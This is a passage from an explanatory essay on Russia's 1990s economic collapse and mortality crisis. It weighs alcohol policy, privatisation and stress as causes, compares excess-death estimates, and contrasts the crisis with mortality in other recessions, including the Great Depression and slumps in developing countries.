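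| Year | Too little demand | Shortage of materials | Shortage of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 4% | 82% | 18% |
| 1992 | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| 1993 | 41% | 23% | 62% |
| 1994 | 48% | 19% | 64% |
| 1995 | 47% | 22% | 64% |

The 82% figure is a poor test of the theory, because price controls were still in force in 1991 and can cause shortages by themselves. But about a fifth of Russian firms still lacked materials years after the government had freed most prices, compared with 3% to 6% in Poland. Between 1992 and 1995, Russian firms lost 7% to 18% of their working hours to complete stoppages. Missing materials directly caused 35% to 53% of that loss, or about 4% to 6% of all working hours. That is a serious loss, but much smaller than the fall in output. From 1993, firms complained far more often about a lack of money or customers.

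Other explanations for the fall in output don't require suppliers to withdraw. The most widely accepted one in 1997 was that workers needed to move from declining state firms to new private ones, which would have meant lower real wages for some of them. Wage-setting and politics prevented those cuts, so employment and output fell instead. Some economists thought that part of the fall was an investment in reorganisation that wasn't counted in the statistics. Others blamed corrupt officials, because if a business needs permits from many of them, their combined demands for bribes may exceed its profits.

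Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny blamed the fall in output on partial price reform, which let private buyers outbid state firms that still had to pay fixed prices. Under their theory, the remedy is to free all prices, whereas in Blanchard and Kremer's model even full liberalisation can reduce output for a while. Blanchard and Kremer think the shortages after 1992 favour their account. They also point to China, where output rose during the reforms, the government kept delivery quotas for state factories, and industry was less specialised. These explanations are mostly compatible, and nobody seems to have measured how much each contributed.

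### Life expectancy falls twice

Russia's death rate rose as its economy collapsed. Life expectancy at birth is the average age people would reach if one year's death rates applied throughout their lives. It falls as soon as death rates rise, but it doesn't predict how long babies born that year will live.

The figures below for 1991, 1994 and 2019 come from *Mortality in Russia Since the Fall of the Soviet Union* (Brainerd, 2021). The 1989 figures are calculated from numbers in *Transition, Recession and Mortality Crisis in the Former Soviet Bloc* (Cornia, 2022), and the 2001 figures come from *Russian mortality trends for 1991-2001* (Men, Brennan and colleagues, 2003).

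| Year | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 64.2 | 74.5 |
| 1991 | 63.4 | 74.2 |
| 1994 | 57.4 | 71.1 |
| 2001 | 58.9 | 71.8 |
| 2019 | 68.2 | 78.2 |

Life expectancy in Russia fell by six years for men and about three for women between 1991 and 1994. Men had regained more than half of their loss by 1998, when their life expectancy was about 61. It then fell by 2.7 years between 1998 and 2003, after the rouble crisis.

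Lasting improvement in life expectancy began in 2004. Men gained 6.6 years and women 4.6 between 2003 and 2014, according to *Recent Mortality Trend Reversal in Russia* (Timonin, Danilova and colleagues, 2017). By 2019 life expectancy was at a record high for both. Russia then had about 1.03 million excess deaths during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021, according to *COVID-19 and excess mortality in Russia*.

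### Who died, and of what

Russia's death rate rose most in middle age, whereas mortality crises usually hit infants and old people hardest. Brainerd's figures show that between 1989 and 1994 it more than doubled for men aged 40 to 44 and rose by 85% for women of the same age. It rose by about 20% for people aged 75 to 79 and fell slightly for boys aged 5 to 9. A study by Men and colleagues attributes over 80% of the rise in age-adjusted mortality between 1991 and 1994 to people aged 35 to 69. People with little education fared worst. Cornia cites research finding that the gap in remaining life expectancy at age 40 between the most and least educated Russians grew from about five years in 1988 to ten in 1998.

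Most of the additional deaths were from circulatory disease, such as heart attacks and strokes, or from external causes, such as accidents, poisoning, murder and suicide. External causes mattered most among young adults and circulatory disease among the middle-aged. In 1994 the suicide rate for men aged 50 to 54 reached 140 per 100,000. Deaths from tuberculosis and other infections also rose fast, but from such a low level that they added little to the total. Researchers still disagree about how much alcohol, privatisation and stress contributed to these deaths.

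Cancer mortality barely changed, which suggests that the rise in other death rates was not just the result of undercounting the living population. An undercount would have raised the cancer death rate too.

### How many excess deaths?

According to *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, 2012), Russia had about 224,000 more deaths in 1992 than in 1989, 546,000 more in 1993, 718,000 more in 1994 and 620,000 more in 1995. The excess over the four years was about 2.1 million deaths.

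But 1989 was an unusual year to start from. The death rate had risen steadily from 1960 to 1984, then dropped suddenly when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev launched a campaign against alcohol in 1985. The campaign officially ended in 1988, but its effects lingered. Alexander Nemtsov's *Alcohol-related human losses in Russia in the 1980s and 1990s* estimates that the campaign saved 1.22 million lives between 1986 and 1991. The Population Reference Bureau warns that comparing the campaign's best years, 1986 and 1987, with the worst years of the 1990s exaggerates how quickly mortality worsened.

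The estimate of excess deaths depends heavily on the baseline death rate. Russia had about 148 million people, so raising the baseline by one death per thousand people a year lowers the estimate by about 590,000 over four years. The table applies four baselines to 1992–95.

| Baseline | Expected deaths per thousand people a year | Excess deaths, 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1986, during the campaign | 10.5 | 2.2 million |
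| 1989 | 10.7 | 2.1 million |
| 1984, before the campaign | 11.6 | 1.6 million |
| The trend of 1960–84, extended | about 13.3 | 0.6 million |

The baseline in the last row extends the rise in the death rate between 1960 and 1984, when it went from about 7.4 to 11.6 per thousand. One argument for this baseline is that the death rate largely returned to the old trend later in the 1990s. Part of the trend reflects an ageing population, but Bhattacharya and colleagues find that age-adjusted death rates had been rising too. But extending the trend assumes that Russians' health would have kept getting worse for another decade whatever the government did, which seems a low standard for judging the reforms. The 1984 rate is a reasonable compromise, and it still gives well over a million excess deaths in four years.

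The main estimates for Russia also cover different people and periods.

| Estimate | People and years | Baseline | Excess deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya and colleagues | Everyone, 1992–95 | Number of deaths in 1989 | 2.1 million |
| Cornia | Everyone, 1989–94 | Number of deaths in 1989 | 1.6 million |
| Cornia | Everyone, 1999–2005 | Number of deaths in 1989 | 3.2 million |
| Cornia | Everyone, 1989–2014 | Number of deaths in 1989 | 12.2 million |
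| Men and colleagues | Ages 15–69, 1992–2001 | Death rates of 1991 | 2.8 million |
| Men and colleagues | Ages 15–69, 1992–2001 | Death rates falling by about 3% a year, as in the Czech Republic | 4.0 million |

Cornia's total of 12.2 million needs the most caution. He lacked the data to adjust it for age, so it includes the extra deaths that come with an ageing population. He thinks ageing explains only a modest part of the total, but its effect grows with time. Once life expectancy is back at its 1989 level, deaths above the 1989 number come mainly from changes in the population rather than a higher risk of death at a given age.

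Ageing explains much less of the rise in the death rate in the early 1990s. The age-adjusted rate of premature death among Russian men rose by 68% between 1990 and 1994, according to *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region*.

The estimate of 2.8 million is probably the best single figure for the decade after the Soviet collapse, because Men and colleagues used death rates for each age group. But it leaves out everyone aged 70 or over, and its 1991 baseline may still have benefited slightly from the anti-alcohol campaign. The figure of 4.0 million uses a more demanding comparison, estimating how many people would have lived if Russia's health had improved as fast as a more successful neighbour's.

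In another well-known estimate, quoted in The Moscow Times' *alcohol blamed for half of premature deaths in 90s*, the cancer researcher David Zaridze attributed three million Russian deaths to increased drinking since 1987. This estimate covers deaths from one cause rather than all deaths above a baseline.

Regional totals are also easy to mistake for Russian ones. UNICEF's figure of 3.26 million excess deaths in 1990–99 is for all of Eastern Europe (cited in Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues, 2021, *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?*). IZA World of Labor's *The mortality crisis in transition economies* gives ten million for Europe's former communist countries in 1990–2000. These totals differ by a factor of three over almost the same years, so they must come from different methods or sets of countries. Cornia's total for the region in 1989–2014 is about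 18 million, with roughly two thirds of the deaths in Russia.

### When did Russia recover?

Russia's official output had returned to about its 1989 level by 2007. Male life expectancy took five or six years longer, returning to its 1989 level in 2012 according to Cornia and in 2013 according to IZA World of Labor. The gap would probably be larger if the output figures had included unreported business, because they would then have shown a smaller fall to recover from.

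By 2012, Russian men's life expectancy had only returned to its 1989 level, while death rates in many other countries had kept falling. In 1991, the age-adjusted death rate of Russian men was about 20% higher than that of Czech men. By 2000, it was twice the Czech rate, because the Russian rate had risen and the Czech rate had fallen.

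## What caused the deaths in Russia?

Most researchers agree that heavy drinking killed many of the Russians who died early in the 1990s, but they disagree about why people drank so heavily and how many would have died anyway. Some blame alcohol policy, first the end of Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign and then cheap vodka. Others blame the economic upheaval, especially rapid privatisation, job losses and the resulting stress. The crisis was more of an emergent failure if the upheaval was the main cause, because nobody decides that thousands of firms should stop paying wages at once, whereas a government can decide to keep vodka cheap.

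Some other possible causes are easier to rule out. Azarova and colleagues point out that pollution fell as factories closed, and that smoking and diets didn't get much worse.

### How many deaths did alcohol cause?

The best-known study comes from Izhevsk, an industrial city of 650,000 people on the western side of the Urals. Leon, Saburova and colleagues (2007), in *Hazardous alcohol drinking and premature mortality in Russia*, compared men who had died with living men from the same city. They found that 51% of the dead men had been problem drinkers or had drunk alcohol that isn't meant for drinking, such as aftershave. Among the living men the figure was 13%. After adjustment for smoking and education, the odds of death were six times as high for these drinkers (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 7.3). If the drinking caused the whole difference, it accounted for this share of the deaths:

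$$0.51\times\frac{6-1}{6}=0.425$$

The researchers learned about the dead men by interviewing people who had lived with them. They obtained interviews for 1,750 of the 2,835 men aged 25 to 54 who died over two years from October 2003, according to *Hazardous alcohol consumption responsible for almost half of deaths among men*, a press release from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The interviews leave out men who lived alone, and a widow may remember her husband's drinking differently from a woman whose husband is alive.

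David Zaridze's team did a much larger study in three Siberian cities. They asked the families of 30,000 dead men and 20,000 dead women what the deceased used to drink, according to Oxford University's *Half of all premature deaths of Russian adults down to alcohol*. They attributed 59% of men's deaths and 33% of women's deaths between the ages of 15 and 54 to alcohol. In *Alcohol and cause-specific mortality in Russia* (2009), they concluded that alcohol accounts for most of the large fluctuations in Russian mortality.

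*The burden of disease in Russia from 1980 to 2016* gives lower estimates than Zaridze's team, attributing 34% of men's deaths and 20% of women's deaths between 15 and 49 to alcohol. It explains the gap by suggesting that people in the Siberian cities the team studied may drink more than other Russians, and that the team used an implausibly high figure for the risk of injury. *Alcohol, drinking pattern and all-cause, cardiovascular and alcohol-related mortality in Eastern Europe* also points out that people who drink aftershave tend to be poor, isolated and out of work. Some of them might therefore have died early even if they had been sober. But such people rarely volunteer for studies that track deaths over time, so those studies probably miss some of the harm from alcohol.

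Two later studies questioned people while they were still alive, which avoids biased memories. Tomkins, Collier and colleagues followed 2,000 Izhevsk men from 2003 to 2009 and concluded that *Hazardous Alcohol Consumption Is a Major Factor in Male Premature Mortality* (2012). For *Alcohol and mortality in Russia* (2014), Zaridze, Lewington and colleagues interviewed 200,000 adults in the three Siberian cities and followed them until 2010. Oxford University quotes Zaridze as saying that dangerous drinkers greatly reduce their risk of an early death as soon as they stop.

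Diseases of the heart and circulation caused a large part of the rise in deaths, but the case for blaming alcohol is weakest for heart disease. *Mortality and life expectancy in post-communist countries* (Popov, 2018) cites a ten-year survey of 41,000 people in which even heavy drinkers had about half as many heart problems as people who had never drunk. The Eastern European study found no clear effect of binge drinking on deaths, except those directly related to alcohol. This weakens the usual reply that Russians drink in binges, which are much harder on the heart than moderate drinking.

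Alcohol probably caused between a third and a half of early deaths among Russian men in the years these studies cover. That doesn't explain why deaths rose so sharply, since drinking could cause 40% of deaths every year without any rise. For alcohol to explain the rise, something must have changed in how much people drank, what they drank, or how well they could survive it.

### The end of Gorbachev's campaign

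The Soviet anti-alcohol campaign of 1985 cut state production of vodka and other spirits by 30 to 40% in a year and twice raised prices by about a quarter, according to Bhattacharya and colleagues. Shops couldn't sell vodka or wine before two in the afternoon on working days. A worker caught drunk on the job could lose one or two weeks' wages. People responded by making moonshine, stealing industrial alcohol and buying unusually large amounts of glass cleaner, apparently to drink.

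Even with moonshine included, annual consumption fell from an estimated 14.2 litres of pure alcohol per person in 1984 to 10.7 in 1987, according to *The association between alcohol use, alcohol use disorders and tuberculosis (TB)*. *Alcohol-Related Morbidity and Mortality* reports that men's age-adjusted death rate from circulatory disease fell by 9% over the same years.

*Contribution of alcohol in accident related mortality in Belarus* separates fatal accidents and injuries in Russia's neighbour by whether the victim had alcohol in the blood. During Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign, deaths with alcohol fell by 38%, while the others hardly changed. This makes it unlikely that deaths fell simply because his reforms made people more hopeful.

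The leadership dropped the campaign in 1988 because it was unpopular and cost the state revenue, but drinking recovered only in the early 1990s, partly because production took time to restart. The death rate could then have risen in two ways. People who resumed their old habits would have died at the old rate, and some heavy drinkers whose deaths the campaign had delayed by a few years would have died then.

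Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this by comparing 77 regions. Their reasoning was that the campaign should have saved most lives where people had drunk most, and that its end should have cost most lives there too. In simplified form, their equation for the death rate $m$ in region $r$ and year $y$ is

$$m_{ry}=\beta_y A_r+\delta_r+\delta_y+\varepsilon_{ry}.$$

Here $A_r$ is the region's drinking before the campaign, in litres per person, and the $\delta$ terms account for permanent differences between regions and nationwide changes in each year. The last term is random error. The coefficient $\beta_y$ measures how many extra deaths per thousand people were associated with each extra litre. It was −0.24 in 1988 and +0.41 in 1995, which is the pattern the researchers expected.

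They calculated the number of deaths by multiplying each coefficient by 14.38 litres, the median region's consumption. They estimate that the campaign prevented 1.6 million deaths and that its end led to 2.15 million between 1992 and 1995. The second figure is slightly more than the total rise in deaths since 1989. Adding local income, employment and private manufacturing to the equation hardly changed the results.

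Comparisons with other places also fit this explanation. Deaths in the Baltic states, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova fell and rose much as they did in Russia. The swing was smaller in Soviet republics with many Muslims, and absent in Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, which never had the campaign. Bhattacharya and colleagues also used American data to simulate a country that cuts down on drinking and then starts again. In the simulation, the extra deaths appeared two or three years after people went back to drinking and continued for over a decade.

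Still, this estimate has wide margins of error, and it explains the whole rise in deaths, leaving none of it to hyperinflation, unpaid wages and the collapse of industry. Multiplying by the full 14.38 litres assumes that the campaign and its end would have made no difference in a region where nobody drank, which is a long extrapolation from differences between heavier- and lighter-drinking regions. The comparison also can't easily distinguish a rebound after the campaign from the effects of economic stress. If frightened people drink more, especially where heavy drinking is already normal, an economic shock will also cause the most deaths in those regions.

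Popov objects that the rebound in deaths was several times larger than the original fall. The gap is much smaller in Bhattacharya and colleagues' figures, and would be smaller still if their total for lives saved included 1987. But their simulation spreads the delayed deaths over more than a decade, so only some of them occur in the four worst years.

In their 2021 reply, Azarova and colleagues reran the analysis on the original data and divided Russia in two. In 18 eastern regions, with about a fifth of the population, they found 675,000 excess deaths in the 1990s but only 13,000 lives saved by the campaign. A rebound can only include people the campaign had saved, so it can't explain the eastern deaths. They say there is no evidence of a rebound in the rest of Russia.

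Their table gives the rebound more support than that. Outside the east, it shows clear reductions in deaths during the campaign years, and the coefficients for 1992 to 1995 add up to about four fifths of the original ones. Only the 1994 coefficient is statistically significant, but dividing the data makes every estimate less precise. They also chose the split by leaving out regions one at a time to find the ones that most influenced the result, then grouping those with their neighbours. A split chosen that way is likely to weaken almost any finding.

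Their other test is more damaging to the rebound theory. If the theory is right, deaths should have risen most where drinking had fallen most during the campaign. Azarova and colleagues measured the fall in drinking directly and found that it predicted lives saved in the 1980s but no additional deaths between 1992 and 2000. Across 534 towns in European Russia, later death rates were lower in regions where drinking had fallen more. The regional figures for moonshine are rough estimates, and errors in them can hide a real effect but don't easily reverse it.

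The end of the anti-alcohol campaign almost certainly raised the death rate from its artificially low level of the late 1980s, but it is much less clear that it pushed the rate far above its 1984 level. By 1993 Russians were drinking an estimated 14.5 litres of pure alcohol per person a year, hardly more than before the campaign, but many more of them were dying.

### Cheap vodka

The estimates may miss some of the drinking. *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017* describes how state control of alcohol production and sales disappeared almost overnight after the Soviet collapse, and countless kiosks began selling cheap drink. Official sales figures from 1992 leave out private shops and restaurants. Deaths from alcohol poisoning rose from about 10 per 100,000 people in 1990–91 to nearly 40 in 1994, which suggests that people were drinking more than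 the figures show, or drinking worse alcohol. Quality did fall, with trade inspectors rejecting 5.6% of alcoholic drinks as substandard in 1991 and 30.4% in 1994.

The political scientist Daniel Treisman blames the low price of vodka. According to Popov's summary of Treisman's 2010 paper, vodka became 77% cheaper relative to other goods between December 1990 and December 1994, and differences in its price across regions and years closely matched differences in mortality. Competition and poor tax collection lowered the price, but Treisman thinks politicians mattered more, because they remembered how much people had hated Gorbachev's anti-alcohol campaign and kept the price of vodka from rising with other prices during the inflation.

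How many deaths could this explain? When Azarova and colleagues reran Treisman's analysis, a 1% rise in the amount of vodka that an average income could buy went with about 0.1% more deaths among working-age men. A 77% price cut lets the same income buy 4.3 times as much vodka. The estimate then implies

$$4.3^{0.103}\approx1.16,$$

or about 16% more deaths, compared with the actual rise of 68% in men's rate of premature death. The calculation is crude, because Treisman's data start only in 1995 and real incomes were falling, but it suggests that the price was a substantial cause and nowhere near the only one.

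Azarova and colleagues again divided the country and found a statistically significant link only in the east. This doesn't refute Treisman, because the estimate for the rest of Russia was slightly larger but less precise. Their better objection is that drinkers could replace vodka with other alcohol. A study of Russian households found that people who faced higher vodka prices switched to homemade alcohol and consumed about as much alcohol as before. Some switched to aftershave and medicinal tinctures, which were even cheaper. Higher vodka prices might therefore have saved few lives, or even caused more deaths.

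Evidence from the 2000s is just as contested. Oxford University reports that spirits consumption fell by about a third after the government introduced new alcohol controls in 2006, and that the risk of death before 55 fell by a similar amount. But *The Huge Reduction in Adult Male Mortality in Belarus and Russia* finds that alcohol-related deaths had begun to fall before the main controls took effect.

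### Rapid privatisation

In a 2009 paper in *The Lancet*, David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee compared death rates across post-communist countries. They found that working-age men died at higher rates where governments had carried out mass privatisation, the very fast transfer of a large share of state firms to private owners. They thought unemployment was the main link between privatisation and the deaths. The economist Jeffrey Sachs attacked the paper in the *Financial Times* within days, and *The Economist* covered the quarrel under the headline "Mass Murder and the Market".

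The more serious challenge came from two re-analyses in *The Lancet* the following year, one by John Earle and Scott Gehlbach and the other by Christopher Gerry, Tomasz Mickiewicz and Zlatko Nikoloski. Both teams questioned, on methodological grounds, whether mass privatisation had increased mortality. Comparing countries has two problems. Countries that privatised quickly may have differed in other ways that affect health, such as whether they had been through Gorbachev's campaign, and national averages can't show whether the people who died had any connection to the privatised firms.

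Azarova, Irdam and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns*, tried to avoid both problems. They chose 20 Russian towns that each depended on one large employer. In ten, the employer had transferred at least 90% of its shares to new owners within two years. In the other ten, it had transferred less than half in any two-year period. They matched the two groups on eight characteristics, nearly all measured in 1991. Interviewers then visited every fourth household along a route and asked people about their parents, siblings and first husbands.

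This produced records of 12,086 working-age men, of whom 1,190 died between 1992 and 1998. Adjusted for age, the death rate was 15% higher in the fast-privatised towns. Adjusted also for education, occupation, drinking, smoking, marriage and hardship, it was 13% higher, with a confidence interval from 1% to 26%. The gap continued after 1998.

This is the best evidence against rapid privatisation, but it depends on 20 towns. Men in the same town share the same factory, hospital and water, so the 12,086 men provide much weaker evidence about privatisation than 12,086 independent cases would. One badly run plant could account for part of the gap, and the low end of the interval is already close to zero. The drinking data are also odd, because men who had given up alcohol had a death rate 38% below that of men who drank a couple of times a year. A likely reason is that relatives described each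 man's habits at the end of his life or in 2014–15, and men who died in the 1990s had had less time to give up.

Even if the 13% figure is right, it accounts for only part of the crisis, since death rates also rose in towns that privatised slowly. It also measures the effect of how fast towns privatised, because nearly all of them did so eventually. When Azarova and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2021, accounting for the campaign and the price of vodka, the effect was still 12% to 15%. King worked on the original paper, the town study and the reply, so they aren't independent confirmations.

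It is uncertain how privatisation would have killed people. Large Soviet employers provided housing, clinics, meals and child care, and town councils often couldn't afford to take these over. Job losses and fear could also have driven men to drink, but a study of 30 towns from the same project gives little support to this explanation. *Hazardous alcohol consumption in slow- and fast-privatized Russian industrial towns* (Gugushvili, Azarova and colleagues, 2024) found that men in fast-privatised one-company towns were no more likely to drink homemade alcohol than men in slow-privatised ones. In towns with several large employers, fast privatisation was associated with over three times the odds of drinking it, but there were only about five such towns.

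### Lost jobs and stress

Privatisation was one shock among many. Popov, who also worked on the study of 20 towns, thinks stress is the most likely cause of both the drinking and the deaths. His main evidence comes from Giovanni Andrea Cornia and Renato Paniccià, who built an index of stress from unemployment, job changes, migration, divorce and inequality. The index predicted changes in life expectancy well across post-communist countries. Men in their forties and fifties who lost their jobs, had to move or got divorced were among the most likely to die early.

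Women's deaths are also consistent with rapid privatization having contributed to the crisis. Russian women drank much less than men, but between 1990 and 1994 men's and women's losses of life expectancy were closely correlated (0.8). Deaths among men in their late thirties also rose steeply in Hungary, where there had been no anti-alcohol campaign. Gábor Scheiring and colleagues studied Hungarian towns and found that longer state ownership seemed to protect people's health, which suggests that the pace of privatization in industrial towns mattered outside Russia too.

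Researchers cannot measure the stress of people who died 30 years ago, so they use unemployment, poverty or divorce as proxies, with mixed results. In Treisman's data, higher unemployment was associated with more deaths among men in most of Russia but fewer in the east. Treisman argues that stress has only a weak connection with drinking and ill health.

The timing also fits the stress explanation poorly. Deaths rose again between 1998 and 2003, while output was growing. Popov suggests that the sharp fall in real incomes after the rouble crisis was stressful enough by itself. In 2008–09, Russian output fell by over 10% and unemployment rose from 5.4% to 9.4%, but life expectancy didn't fall. Popov thinks people may have adjusted by then, and that those who couldn't had already died. That may be true, but the theory is hard to test if it can explain both a rise in deaths and no rise. The alcohol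 controls of 2006 may also explain why life expectancy didn't fall in 2008–09.

### Did the health service fail?

Access to health care and its quality got worse during the crisis, according to *Between 'Pioneers' of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its 'Late Followers'*, but few researchers consider this a main cause of the deaths. Infant mortality fell over the longer period, which would be unexpected if medical care had collapsed. Bhattacharya and colleagues' results changed little when they controlled for the number of doctors and hospital beds in each region. Across the 534 towns, death rates were lower where there were more doctors but higher where there were more hospital beds.

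Popov argues that worse health care should take several years to raise the death rate. That is convincing for cancer screening but less so for a heart attack when no ambulance comes. Counts of doctors and beds don't show whether ambulances had fuel or hospitals had drugs, so health care may have mattered more than these studies suggest.

### Why the explanations overlap

Researchers who blame alcohol and researchers who blame the economy can both be right about most of the deaths. Suppose yearly deaths per thousand men depend on the men's jobs and the price of vodka as follows.

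| | Expensive vodka | Cheap vodka |
|---|---|---|
| Men keep their jobs | 10 | 12 |
| Men lose their jobs | 12 | 20 |

If vodka becomes cheap and men lose their jobs, deaths rise from 10 to 20. Preventing either change would have prevented eight of the ten additional deaths, so there is no correct way to divide the rise between the two causes.

Drinking can also be a step between job loss and death. A researcher who compares only men who drink equally will then miss most of the harm from losing a job, because much of that harm comes through drinking. *Identifying the determinants of premature mortality in Russia*, which describes the design of the Izhevsk research, treats unemployment as a possible step in the chain of causes. In the 20 towns, adjusting for drinking, smoking, marriage and hardship lowered the effect of fast privatisation only from 17% to 13%. Either most of that effect, if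 it is real, did not come through these factors, or the relatives' answers were too vague to measure the drinking.

Heavy drinking can also cause men to lose their jobs. Gugushvili and colleagues found that men who had been dismissed had four times the odds of drinking surrogates such as mouthwash or aftershave. The odds were over eight times as high for men who had been unemployed for long periods in the 1980s. Soviet factories then kept on far more workers than they needed, so a man who couldn't hold a job may well have had a drinking problem already. The link with unemployment in the 1990s was much weaker and could have been due to chance. *Alcohol and fatal life trajectories in Russia* (Saburova, Keenan and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with close relatives of dead men about how drinking, work, family and illness had affected one another over the men's lives. This approach probably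 suits the question better than a search for one original cause, though it can't give a national total.

### Was the crisis an emergent failure?

Nobody seems to have wanted these deaths, and most of the people involved had understandable reasons for what they did. Soviet leaders wanted revenue, and later politicians feared protests over vodka. Firms without cash stopped paying wages. Kiosk owners sold what their customers would buy. The crisis therefore passes the first two tests for an emergent failure, but it is harder to say whether any one act would have killed many people by itself.

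The government's alcohol policy probably would have caused deaths even in a stable economy. Once the anti-alcohol campaign ended, Russians would presumably have gone back to drinking and dying roughly as they had in 1984. The difference between the 1984 and 1989 death rates amounts to about half a million deaths over four years. Abolishing controls on sales and keeping vodka cheap could have killed more people in any economy, especially one with so many heavy drinkers. These deaths mostly fail the third test, even though no official intended them.

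Rapid privatisation is a mixed case. The government chose the speed, but the harm depended on what thousands of managers then did about jobs, wages and clinics. It also depended on everything else that was going wrong. In a healthy economy, a man dismissed after his factory was privatised might have found work nearby, and a solvent town council might have taken over the factory's clinic.

The rest of the crisis arose among firms, workers and sellers, and this part passes all three tests. A factory that lost a supplier couldn't pay its workers, who then couldn't pay anyone else. Unpaid wages at one firm would have done only local harm, and cheap vodka from one kiosk would have made no visible difference to the death rate. Many such firms and kiosks together left millions of people poor and frightened, with cheap alcohol easy to find.

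The Russian crisis was therefore probably in large part an emergent failure, more clearly so than the Bengal famine, but alcohol policy accounts for too many of the deaths to call the crisis wholly emergent. The markets for industrial parts, credit and labour worked badly because they barely existed yet. The vodka market, however, worked much as an economist would predict, since sellers multiplied and the price fell once the controls had gone. The Soviet government had cut drinking by a quarter in three years. The Russian state of the 1990s was far weaker, but it could at least have tried to keep spirits expensive and poisonous substitutes off the shelves. It didn't introduce major new controls until the mid-2000s.

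## Why have other economic collapses killed far fewer people?

Most economic slumps have killed far fewer people than the collapses in Bengal and Russia. In rich countries, the death rate has often fallen while unemployment rose. This is the best evidence for the recoverable-loss view, because it suggests that a recession may even save lives.

### Deaths in American recessions

In *Are Recessions Good For Your Health?*, Ruhm (1996) compared each American state with itself between 1972 and 1991. Comparing states with each other would have been misleading, because poor places tend to have more illness as well as fewer jobs. When unemployment rose, total deaths fell, and so did deaths from nine of the ten causes he examined, all except suicide. In the version he published in 2000, each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with about 0.5% fewer deaths. Ruhm suggested that people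 with less work have more time to look after themselves and see a doctor, and that jobs can be bad for health.

The pattern then seemed to fade. *Recessions, Healthy No More?* (Ruhm, 2013) used data up to 2009 and found that total mortality had become essentially unrelated to the state of the economy.

The Great Recession of 2007–09 provided a better test, because it hit some parts of the United States much harder than others. *Lives versus Livelihoods* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, 2025) divided the country into 741 local labour markets and compared death rates before and after the shock. For each percentage point that unemployment rose, the age-adjusted death rate fell by 0.5%. National unemployment rose by 4.6 points, which implies that the annual death rate was 2.3% lower, or roughly 55,000 fewer deaths a year. The reduction lasted at least ten years, though the later estimates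 are less precise. When the researchers surveyed over 300 experts, half predicted that the recession had raised mortality and only 27% predicted a fall.

Finkelstein and colleagues think cleaner air did more than extra free time to reduce deaths during the recession. Pollution fell most where the slump was deepest, and that fall could account for anything from a fifth of the reduction in deaths to all of it. Free time can't explain much of the reduction, since about three quarters of the people whose deaths the recession prevented or delayed were 65 or older, and few of them had jobs to lose.

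Their method misses any harm that the recession did equally everywhere, for example through the stock-market crash. The average also hides harm to individuals. Other research they cite finds that losing a job raises a worker's risk of death. A factory closure may therefore lengthen the life of a retired woman nearby while shortening the life of a man who worked there.

### The Great Depression

The Great Depression suggests that even a deep slump need not raise overall mortality. American output fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and unemployment reached 22.9%. Yet *Life and death during the Great Depression* (Tapia Granados and Diez Roux, 2009) reports that life expectancy rose from 57.1 years to 63.3. Non-white Americans gained about eight years. Suicides increased, but they made up less than 2% of deaths.

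Tapia Granados and Diez Roux also compared yearly changes in life expectancy, $\Delta e$, with economic growth, $g$, in per cent, for 1920 to 1940. They found

$$\Delta e=0.88-0.20\,g.$$

Life expectancy would rise by 0.88 years in a year without growth and by 1.88 years if output fell by 5%, but would drop slightly if output grew by 5%. One suggested explanation is that in a boom people work longer hours, sleep less, smoke and drink more, breathe dirtier air and have more accidents. Traffic deaths dropped sharply in 1932, the worst year of the Great Depression.

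The six-year gain probably overstates the improvement during the Depression. Life expectancy had dipped in 1928 and 1929, so a count from 1929 starts at a low point. Compared with a forecast from earlier trends, overall life expectancy in the early 1930s was not unusually high, although that of non-white Americans was. David Stuckler, who blamed rapid privatisation for deaths in Russia, later studied the Depression with different colleagues, using records from 114 American cities. Their conclusion is the title of the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA*, but they didn't find a mortality crisis either.

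The Depression may have done some delayed harm. Cutler, Huang and Lleras-Muney (2016), in *Economic Conditions and Mortality*, followed more than 100 birth cohorts in 32 countries and found that people who lived through bad economic times while growing up, especially as teenagers, died at higher rates after 45. They estimate that Americans born in 1915 lost about two months of life because of the Depression.

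The New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of relief and public works, began only in 1933, so it can't explain why the death toll stayed low during the worst of the slump. Falling prices probably helped. Consumer prices dropped by about a quarter, so a worker who kept the same wage could buy more food, whereas in Bengal the price of rice rose far faster than wages. Stuckler and his colleagues also mention Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol sales, which lasted until 1933. The ban had already been in force for a decade by 1930, so it can't explain an improvement that began that year, but it may have stopped unemployed Americans from drinking as heavily as many Russians did in the 1990s.

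### The same recession in poorer countries

In poor countries, by contrast, the evidence mostly links falling incomes to more deaths. Baird, Friedman and Schady (2007), in *Aggregate Income Shocks and Infant Mortality in the Developing World*, used data on 1.7 million births in 59 developing countries to study how infant deaths change with national income. Their estimates imply that a 10% fall in income per head leads to 1.9 to 4.6 more infant deaths per thousand births. The link was especially strong in deep slumps. By a rough calculation, large falls in income may have caused more than a million excess deaths in developing countries between 1980 and the mid-2000s. In the 2011 published version, they report that girls were at greater risk than boys.

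The Great Recession seems to have reduced deaths in America but probably increased them in Africa. In *How Many More Infants Are Likely to Die in Africa*, Friedman and Schady (2009) used interviews with 264,000 women in 30 sub-Saharan countries about their children's births and deaths. A 1% fall in income per head was associated with 0.34 to 0.62 more infant deaths per thousand births. The result was similar when they compared children of the same mother born in better and worse years, so changes in which women had children don't fully explain it. They applied these estimates to growth forecasts and predicted 30,000 to 50,000 excess infant deaths in 2009.

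Nearly all the predicted deaths were of girls. In the deepest slumps, income 10% below trend was associated with about 22 more deaths per thousand girls and no clear change for boys. Friedman and Schady found this surprising, because African families don't show the clear preference for sons seen in South Asia. Perhaps families favor boys only when they can't afford to protect everyone.

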